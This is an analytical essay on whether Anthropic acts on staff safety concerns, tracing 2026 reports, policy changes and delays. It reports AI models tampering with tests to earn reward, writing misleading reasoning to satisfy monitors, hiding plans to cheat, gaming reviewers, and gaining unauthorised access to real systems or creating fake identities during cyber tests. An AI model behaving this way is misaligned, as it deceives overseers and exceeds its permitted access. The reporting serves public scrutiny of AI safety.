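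Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that Amodei often describes to staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. A former employee told her that many colleagues think gaining more power is the responsible thing for the company to do, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. An employee who thinks this way could be very worried about AI and still see a colleague's call for delay as dangerous, because delay might give someone worse the lead.

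### The dispute over unreleased models

Axios published the most alarming of these reports on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had models far more capable than anything on sale, and that these models were difficult or at times impossible to control in tests.

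One of the two technical worries raised by Axios' sources was about reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward each time it passes a test. For example, a model that is asked to repair a program and rewarded when the program passes a set of checks can learn either to repair the program or to tamper with the checks. A more capable model will find more ways to tamper, and some of them may get around its safety restrictions.

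The other worry is that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. Developers look for trouble by reading the steps a model writes out before it answers, but some internal models reportedly wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. This makes the tampering worse, because researchers would have looked for signs of it in those steps. Punishing a model for planning to cheat is not a simple remedy, since OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that it can teach the model to cheat without writing the plan down.

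The sources disagreed about what to do, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Intermediate proposals were to keep future models for internal use or to give only selected companies and researchers access to them.

Keeping a model internal stops criminals from using it and outsiders from jailbreaking it. It doesn't protect against a model that deceives its own developers, and a company's staff would be giving that model access to their code and experiments. It also reduces scrutiny, because developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Limited release spreads the benefits and lets more people notice faults, but each new customer adds a risk that something will go wrong. People who want training to stop can point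 out that every other option assumes the company can control what it has already built. The usual objection is that rivals would keep training.

#### What concerns Anthropic

Much of the Axios report isn't specifically about Anthropic. The retellings give one total number of sources for the two companies, without a breakdown. If half the sources were talking about Anthropic, that would be about a dozen people, some of whom might never have worked there. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but the retellings that quote this don't name the researcher's employer. The attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models.

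Three things can be attributed to Anthropic with some confidence. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though that doesn't mean experts have accepted the proof. A company spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security.

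The spokesperson did not dispute that employees were worried, and partly conceded their point with the remark about internal models. That remark is also an argument against one of the compromises under discussion, because a company that thinks internal use is no safer has less reason to hold back a finished model. Anthropic gave neither the length nor the date of the delay, which would otherwise be the most useful part of its reply. "Security" might mean protecting the model from theft or preventing it from escaping, and only the second would address the staff's main fear.

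Anthropic's own publications support part of the story. Its risk report that August described "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and other work and which the company had no plans to release. But the company explained that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, so an unreleased model is not always one that somebody judged too dangerous. The sources in November may have meant a later, stronger model.

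Evidence from outside also supports the worry about control. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two of the actions involved an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute had already seen such behavior when an Anthropic employee said in November that the models were hard to control.

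In August, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of its own model at the time. So by November the disagreement at Anthropic was probably about whether those safeguards were enough, since employees who wanted training to stop evidently thought they were not.

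Some of Axios' sources also thought that top executives had lost touch with the risks. Samuel Marks, however, had written that more senior people at AI developers are usually more worried. The sources may have meant OpenAI's executives. An executive can also fear AI in general without having heard what went wrong in a particular test.

### Fortune on the culture clash

Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article appeared on 28 November, nine days after the listing. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. According to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

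Nolan also interviewed outsiders, whose criticism was much harsher. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Adler was passing on other people's opinions and never worked at Anthropic. He also co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in outside standards. His remark is good evidence that the company has lost support among researchers, but very little evidence about whether an engineer there can stop a launch.

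Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. This responds to critics who say the company betrayed its purpose, but not to the former employees' more modest claim, which a loyal manager could accept because any company struggles to keep its culture intact while hiring thousands of people.

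### Seven articles and one report

An unnamed source can establish that something happened if the source was in a position to see it and the reporter checked. Reporters usually know who their unnamed sources are and can ask for a document or a second witness. If two dozen people describe a debate over whether to stop training, that is strong evidence that the debate exists. Their accounts don't show how many employees want to stop, because the reporters looked for people who knew about the debate, and employees who found it silly had less reason to respond.

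Anonymity also lowers a source's risk. A current employee who speaks anonymously keeps their job if they aren't identified, so their account doesn't offer the proof of sincerity that Coxon's resignation did. An employee who owns shares does lose a little, though, if the article lowers the share price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before trading opened on the day Axios published, but there's no sign that the Axios article caused the fall.

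Within about a day, at least seven outlets had retold the Axios report. They would have published the same articles if Axios had been wrong, so they don't make its report more credible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* and the Daily Sabah article match almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that both used the same agency text.

Retelling also changes the wording. Business Today wrote that "some" employees see serious risks, and Daily Sabah wrote that "many" question whether the technology is too powerful to release. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) reports that multiple sources feel some executives are out of touch, and ends by saying that industry leaders are seriously concerned. In *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, Farrell (2026) describes staff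 "butting heads" with executives. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* is more restrained and mostly describes researchers asking questions. These differences can arise without carelessness, since each writer shortened the text a little and picked a slightly different word.

A report that repeats another is fairly easy to spot, because it credits the other outlet and has the same quotations and description of the sources. Independent confirmation adds something new, such as a document, a named witness or a detail the first reporter lacked. Sun and Tiku probably confirmed each other independently, since they worked for different newspapers and reported Amodei's ideas about corporate power in different words, but one employee may have spoken to both. Some of Fortune's three former employees could also be among Axios' two dozen sources.

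Axios' own earlier reporting is weaker support. In August, one unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had changed how people at the AI labs thought, and that researchers had "a lot of real concern". By November it had more than two dozen sources. Concern probably grew in between, but reporters also receive more calls after publishing such an article.

### What changed, and what else could explain it

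| Date of account | Employees | Account | How the writer knew | What people disagreed about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026, about 2022–23 | about 150 at most | Vendrov | His own memories | Whether commercial work served the mission |
| July 2023 | about 150 | Roose, as recalled for NPR | Weeks of access with the company's consent | Little; nearly everyone shared the same fear |
| July 2023 | about 150 | Vox | Sat in on a meeting | What an experiment would show |
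| January 2026 | over 2,000 | The Atlantic | Named staff | How fast to go |
| 24 November 2026 | more than 5,000 | Axios | More than two dozen unnamed sources, two companies | Whether to release, keep or stop training models |
| 28 November 2026 | more than 5,000 | Nolan | Three former employees, two people familiar, named outsiders | Whether the safety culture is surviving |

The best-established change is in who works at Anthropic, since a company can't hire thousands of people from a small movement of safety researchers. In 2023 even the man selling Claude talked about saving the world. Nobody has shown that recent hires care less about that mission, but a smaller share of them must have joined for that reason alone.

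Roose says he talked to "everyone". If that meant 30 people, it was a fifth of the company, and a reporter in the autumn of 2026 would have had to interview more than 1,000 people to reach the same share. Readers now hear from founders, a few well-known researchers and anonymous sources, but almost nothing from the thousands of other employees.

Disagreement seems to have shifted from what an experiment would show to whether the company should keep training models. Growth may not fully explain this, because several other things changed at the same time.

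Growing press interest is one possible reason later reports found more unhappy employees. In 2023 few reporters thought Anthropic worth a visit, but by March 2026, as Albergotti pointed out, anything its chief executive wrote could become news. Even if the share of unhappy employees had stayed the same, ten times as many reporters would have found more of them.

Reporters' access also changed. Roose and the Vox reporter were guests of the company, and guests tend to meet people who are proud of their work. Most later reporters relied on people the company had not chosen. Limits on what managers can say around a share offering may also have kept some official comments out of articles that autumn. This change in access would probably have made coverage gloomier even if the mood inside the company had stayed the same.

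Reporters also have many more former employees to call. If one in twelve staff left each year, and average headcount was 200 in 2023, 600 in 2024, 1,500 in 2025 and 3,500 in 2026, the company would have nearly 500 former employees by the end of 2026, compared with perhaps a dozen in the summer of 2023. A reporter looking for three critics would have needed one in four of them then, and would need about one in 160 now. Fortune could therefore have found its three former employees even if 98% of leavers had been delighted with the company. The pool may soon grow faster. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

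The remaining difficulty is that the danger has grown. Roose's co-host remarked that being afraid of Claude 2 seemed laughable in 2023. Since then, Anthropic's models have got out of their test environments. Employees who were as free to speak as in 2023 would have more to be alarmed about, and some would reasonably move from arguing about an experiment to arguing about a pause. More alarm in the press could even mean that the culture was working, if the people voicing it were also saying the same things to their managers.

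Hubinger is one of the few people whom outsiders can follow through the whole period. In 2023 he argued with Kaplan, a co-founder, about paperclips in front of a journalist, and in 2026 he said publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He seems to have become freer to speak as the company grew, or at least no less free. But he also rose from research scientist to head of alignment science, so we can't infer from his case how a recently hired research scientist would fare in the same argument.

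## What Anthropic did after concerns were raised

Reporters have shown that people inside Anthropic disagree about how fast to go. But news coverage of a staff argument looks much the same whether the argument stopped a launch or changed nothing, so dated decisions are a better test of whether the disagreement matters. Anthropic made five large decisions between February and November 2026. How much each one shows depends on what staff had said beforehand, what the company gave up, and whether it would have made the decision anyway.

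### The pledge to pause, February 2026

Anthropic's first RSP, of September 2023, required certain safeguards to be ready if a model became capable of certain dangerous things. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not meet that requirement, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, does not include the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

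Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this was only weak evidence of danger. Second, politicians in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, one company might not be able to manage the safeguards for the most capable models alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had judged the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

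Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the fullest account of the company's internal debate in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, so his position differed from that of an ordinary employee with a complaint.

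Karnofsky worried mainly about honesty. People generally understood the next level of safeguards to mean keeping out state-backed hackers. He saw no way to get there within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, and he didn't think Anthropic should pause alone. Everyone who assessed a model therefore knew that finding it needed those safeguards could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

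That admission is unusually useful because few companies let an employee say in public that the company's rules were distorting their judgement. It also casts doubt on the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, since they answered while the old rules were still in force. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for an honest answer. Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let somebody outside the company give the answer. Karnofsky wants outside review too, but he says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that could do it and may become donors to those nonprofits.

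Some colleagues doubted that the new version's roadmap would push people as hard as the old pledge had, and Karnofsky reports a fair amount of discussion about this, particularly within the company. He answered that the pledge had never made staff drop everything else. In his view, it worked because everyone knew that the leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He thought embarrassment and performance reviews could still supply much of that pressure, but conceded that "the company may have to stop training" is a stronger threat. He doesn't say how many people objected or whether any of them got the text changed.

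Competition explains Anthropic's weakening of its safety pledge better than Pentagon pressure does. Anthropic's own executives gave that explanation, and Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* set the change beside news from the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, that the two were unrelated, and the source is probably right. Karnofsky had been working on the change for a year, the Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude and had no obvious interest in when Anthropic paused its training, and three days later the company let the Pentagon's deadline pass without giving in.

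The change hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat and spared it a possible years-long pause. Karnofsky is the best-documented case of an insider changing the company's safety policy. It took him a year, he was close to the leaders, and the result suited the business. He may still have been right, since a good safety culture ought to correct a rule that distorts risk assessments. But any employee who wanted to keep the pledge lost the argument, and none has spoken about it publicly. Mrinank Sharma left two weeks before the change, after writing his confidential paper on accountability, and nobody outside the company knows whether it dealt with the pledge.

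### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

In February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

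In April, Anthropic announced the model but didn't put it on general sale because of what it could do in cyberattacks. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software first, and later extended the programme to about 150 more. Dario Amodei has since counted this among the company's costly choices for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the delay at four months. He was presumably counting from February to June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model with cyber safeguards.

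No employee has publicly said they asked for this or opposed it. If any engineer worried about a general release, the leaders already shared that concern.

Anthropic also had other reasons to hold Mythos back. If criminals had used it to break into a hospital in its first week on sale, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of chips might ration it anyway. A model too dangerous to sell also gets a good deal of free publicity. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced the company to make them.

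Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and May, while its best model, Mythos, was off the market. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but its finances show little sign of a sacrifice. A fast-growing company can hold back a product more easily than a struggling one, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a bad year.

### Models that reached real systems, April to August 2026

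On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do, and an outside firm's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate episode from its own testing.

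The first of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company published the results a week after the search began. So finding the incidents wasn't difficult, but outsiders can't tell whether nobody had proposed the search before July or somebody had and it hadn't seemed urgent.

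If staff had raised concerns earlier, they might have had no evidence to support them. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic described its response on 31 August. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, until it had software that could block escape attempts in real time and alert a person. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but a person still had to check some of the environments, the simulated tasks in which models train. Outside testers had to accept new rules, such as sealing off the test systems and checking the seal before every evaluation.

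Anthropic said in the announcement that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as part of the response to the incidents. But by Anthropic's account, the transfer was part of an effort that began in early April, before the company knew of any of the incidents, and most of the teams had met their targets and could return to their old work by early summer.

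The earlier date makes the transfer better evidence about safety culture, because a group of staff apparently raised a concern and the company rearranged its work before anything had visibly gone wrong. Anthropic says that its security team saw the company's exposure growing faster than its defences and directed a company-wide effort, which took priority over research where necessary. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. If the headcount in April was around 3,100, a figure between the February and September counts, then 150 people were about one in twenty employees.

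The example is weaker because the account comes entirely from the company, which was explaining itself after an embarrassment. Theft of a valuable model would also hurt the business as much as the public, so a security team asking for help has an easier case to make than a researcher asking for a delay. The company also wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", which is where the trouble happened.

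The same post gives a rare example of warnings that people rejected. By the spring Anthropic was making new training environments faster than it could vet them, and some contained faults that let a model collect its reward by cheating. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Automated monitors flag suspect environments and a person decides what to do. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

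To test the effect of faulty environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model was willing to take harmful actions for a high score, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents. It doesn't say how many flags the reviewers dismissed, whether they were overworked, or whether the people who built the environments pressured them. These warnings came from software, but a person whose report was ignored might not send another.

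### From the staff letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The events of the summer followed one another closely.

- 28 July: staff of the AI companies publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses the three incidents.
- 31 August: the company describes its response and promises to say more about pacing.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigns.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier".

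The essay was probably under way before Coxon resigned, although it appeared four days afterwards. On 31 August, eight days before he resigned, Anthropic wrote that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would help the industry coordinate its pace. In the same post, it endorsed a lawful and verifiable way of doing so "as soon as possible". Coxon, whose posts had reached a huge audience, may still have affected the essay's date or tone.

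There is a stronger case that the staff letter influenced Anthropic's plans. Anthropic mentioned the letter in the August post as background to those plans, and the essay contains much the same request. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, so it is hard to tell whether it prompted the plans or reflected views he already held. The incidents, the pauses at OpenAI and a share sale two months away would also have pushed any AI company towards saying something.

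Amodei argued that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and that using that time to advance alignment would greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). "We need to slow down," he said in an interview published the next day in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

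Admitting evaluators costs Anthropic little money but gives up some control over what outsiders learn. It could also give an employee with a concern someone in the building who doesn't report to a founder. If evaluators are allowed to talk to any employee in private and publish without permission, they would be a real addition to the hotline and the RSO. Staff would have less reason to confide in them if Anthropic can veto what they publish, as it could with METR's review in February.

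The essay did not slow anything by itself. Anthropic's lobbyists were meanwhile offering Congress a draft bill with no provisions on pacing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in October that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wasn't persuaded and thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering such a bill in September.

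### The six-week delay, November 2026

On Monday 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In an essay that again called for regulation and a slower industry, he wrote that the company would hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". The start of pretraining moved from November to January, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), a Russian-language report. Anthropic moved more than 100 specialists to security and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its infrastructure. It also introduced a 14-day "cooling-off period" after a model finishes training, during which nobody may use the model to speed up further development.

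Staff concern was on record beforehand, more clearly than in any earlier case. Axios had reported on 24 November that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training new models. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the next day, described the concern as widespread. This coverage can't have caused the delay, because a spokesperson had already told Axios that the company had put off pretraining of a recent model, very likely the same one, to strengthen security. The internal debate might have caused the delay, or the security team might have asked for time, as it did in April, but nobody has said which.

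The delay cost Anthropic money, but the amount is hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would have raised weekly revenue of about $1.3 billion by 10%, and that every later step slipped by the same six weeks. The delay would then have cost roughly $800 million in sales, not counting any customers lost to a rival in the meantime. As a newly listed company, Anthropic had public shareholders to answer to, but it also had strong reasons to avoid another summer of incidents, and InfoCity's figure of 18,000 vulnerabilities suggests that its own systems needed the time.

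Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow significantly because a policy like the RSP required it. He hasn't been proved wrong, since the new RSP contains no commitment to pause and six weeks may not count as a significant slowdown.

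Amodei also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old pledge required a pause when safeguards were missing, whereas this statement makes stopping depend on the leaders changing their minds. That is harder for an employee to bring about, and she could not report their failure to do so as a breach.

Coxon demanded that Anthropic refuse to let its models build their successors on their own. The two-week cooling-off period only partly meets that demand because it is a delay rather than a refusal. Amodei asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI, at least four times as long.

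### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things that troubled him. Amodei replied at length on X. Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in full and summarized both sides.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business, from before the call to pace the frontier |
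| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| RSP 3.0 dropped the commitment to slow or stop alone | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework alongside the RSP | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on misconfiguration | Could have been handled better |
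| The remark "you can't do safety from second place", after a White House accord on AI | Could have been handled better |
| A draft federal law that would override parts of state law | Could have been handled better |

He took responsibility for the last three. The letter shows the most about how information moves through the company. In it, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". But in the 31 August post, the company's researchers had named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, as causes alongside the security failure. So the staff who write to Congress and the researchers who study the models gave different accounts of the same events. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Someone evidently objected, but it isn't clear whether that was a researcher, a congressman or a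 journalist.

Anthropic's draft AI regulatory bill leaked in mid-October. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that it would override important state laws and offer some transparency but little enforcement in exchange, and that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's interests ahead of safety. He wrote that he published quickly partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into it and ask questions. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, was less critical, and thought the bill fairly reasonable, with better rules on auditors than the rival FRONTIER Act, though weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock added that a company might sensibly hesitate to give shutdown powers to a president who disliked it.

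By 20 October, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it would rewrite part of the text. Cimino described the draft, which the company had shared with a small number of congressional offices, as a translation of ideas it had promoted for months. Somebody then gave the text to the press, and the company promised within days to revise it. If employees had objected to the draft earlier, their objections had not succeeded.

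Amodei responded with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, the Mythos delay, the dispute with the Pentagon, support for export controls, the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these were expensive and far outweighed Calvin's list. Many of them were expensive, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss them all as public relations. But he doesn't say that an employee's objection prompted any of them, so they are evidence that the leaders care about safety but not that others can correct them.

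The biological filters also did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap of about 133 million conversations that Anthropic disclosed in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a less likely source of danger than anonymous customers, and Anthropic reported the gap itself, but it lasted eleven months.

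### Older claims of broken promises

Some critics think the February change was part of a pattern. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises the company for including only broad ASL-4 thresholds in its later policy, after it had promised to work out detailed tests that would warn it when a model was getting close to that level. The newsletter Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed the premise. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, the board approves them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is consulted.

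That procedure is a real check on hasty changes, but less of a check on the founders, since the chief executive starts the process and, at least in 2025, another founder was the RSO. Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic's changelog lists four changes in the 29 months up to version 3.0 and four more in the next four and a half months, though some of the later ones may be tiny.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic never bound itself as tightly as people thought. The RSP had always allowed for revision if rivals didn't adopt similar rules. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally, and he wishes the first version had not given it. Critics who commented on his essay were not satisfied. One wrote that he had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was more saddened to see Karnofsky shirk responsibility for government regulation,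 as the commenter believes Amodei does.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's claims that Anthropic's board and trust are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. It also returns to the dispute over non-disparagement clauses. Unnamed former employees reportedly said that the clauses were explicit, and the critic accuses a co-founder of misdescribing them in public as ambiguous. Anthropic had by then promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern, which meets the practical demand but doesn't settle whether the co-founder described the clauses accurately.

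The complaint about the pause is the strongest of these because both sides agree on the facts. Anthropic let people believe in a commitment, staff joined while believing in it, and the company then removed it openly and gave its reasons. Whether to call that a broken promise depends on how much weight one gives to the revision clause, which was always public, though few people seem to have read it as Karnofsky did.

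### The missing denominator

All of this still doesn't reveal how often Anthropic acts on its employees' concerns. The rate is a fraction. If staff raise some number of serious concerns in a year, and leaders act on *a* of them and reject *r*, the share acted on is

*a* / (*a* + *r*).

Outsiders see some of the concerns that Anthropic acted on and almost none of the concerns that staff raised, so they can't tell what share led to action. Suppose six public decisions in 2026 each followed from a different employee concern. Anthropic would have acted on 75% of concerns if staff had raised eight that year, but 5% if they had raised 120.

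Safety concerns that a company acts on are more likely to become public than those it rejects. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, and Amodei listed several such delays when Calvin challenged him. But when a manager turns down a request for three more weeks of testing, the only record may be a few Slack messages. The person who asked can't publish them, and if the model then behaves well in public, she may conclude she was wrong and forget about it.

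The number of concerns Anthropic acted on is also uncertain. Staff concerns may have had no influence on the Mythos release or the September essay, because the leaders already agreed. Counting these two decisions would then overstate how much the company responded to staff. Anthropic may also have quietly acted on hundreds of small warnings, for example by rerunning a test or moving a launch by two days, and leaving those out would understate its response.

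A high share of accepted concerns isn't always good either. Many objections are mistaken, and leaders who accepted every one would never release anything. If 90 of 100 concerns were unfounded, a careful company would reject about 90. It should also accept the ten sound ones, but nobody could tell from the totals alone whether it had.

Two cases of rejected or diluted warnings have become public. Reviewers dismissed flags on faulty training environments, and Anthropic summarised the answers of five employees with doubts about Opus 4.6 too reassuringly. Anthropic chose to report the first case, and the second became public because METR had access to the details. Two cases are too few to estimate how often warnings are rejected or diluted, but they show that it happens.

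An investigator could study this question without waiting for employees to come forward by starting from known failures at Anthropic, such as the incident that went unnoticed from April to July and the filters that didn't run for eleven months. For each one, somebody with access to Slack, email and the hotline's records could search the months before for anyone who had pointed out the problem, then find out who read the message and what they did. The Columbia board did this with the foam strike. The method would miss warnings about dangers that never materialised, so it couldn't produce the full rate either, but it could establish whether the people who saw these failures coming had told anyone. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to try it.
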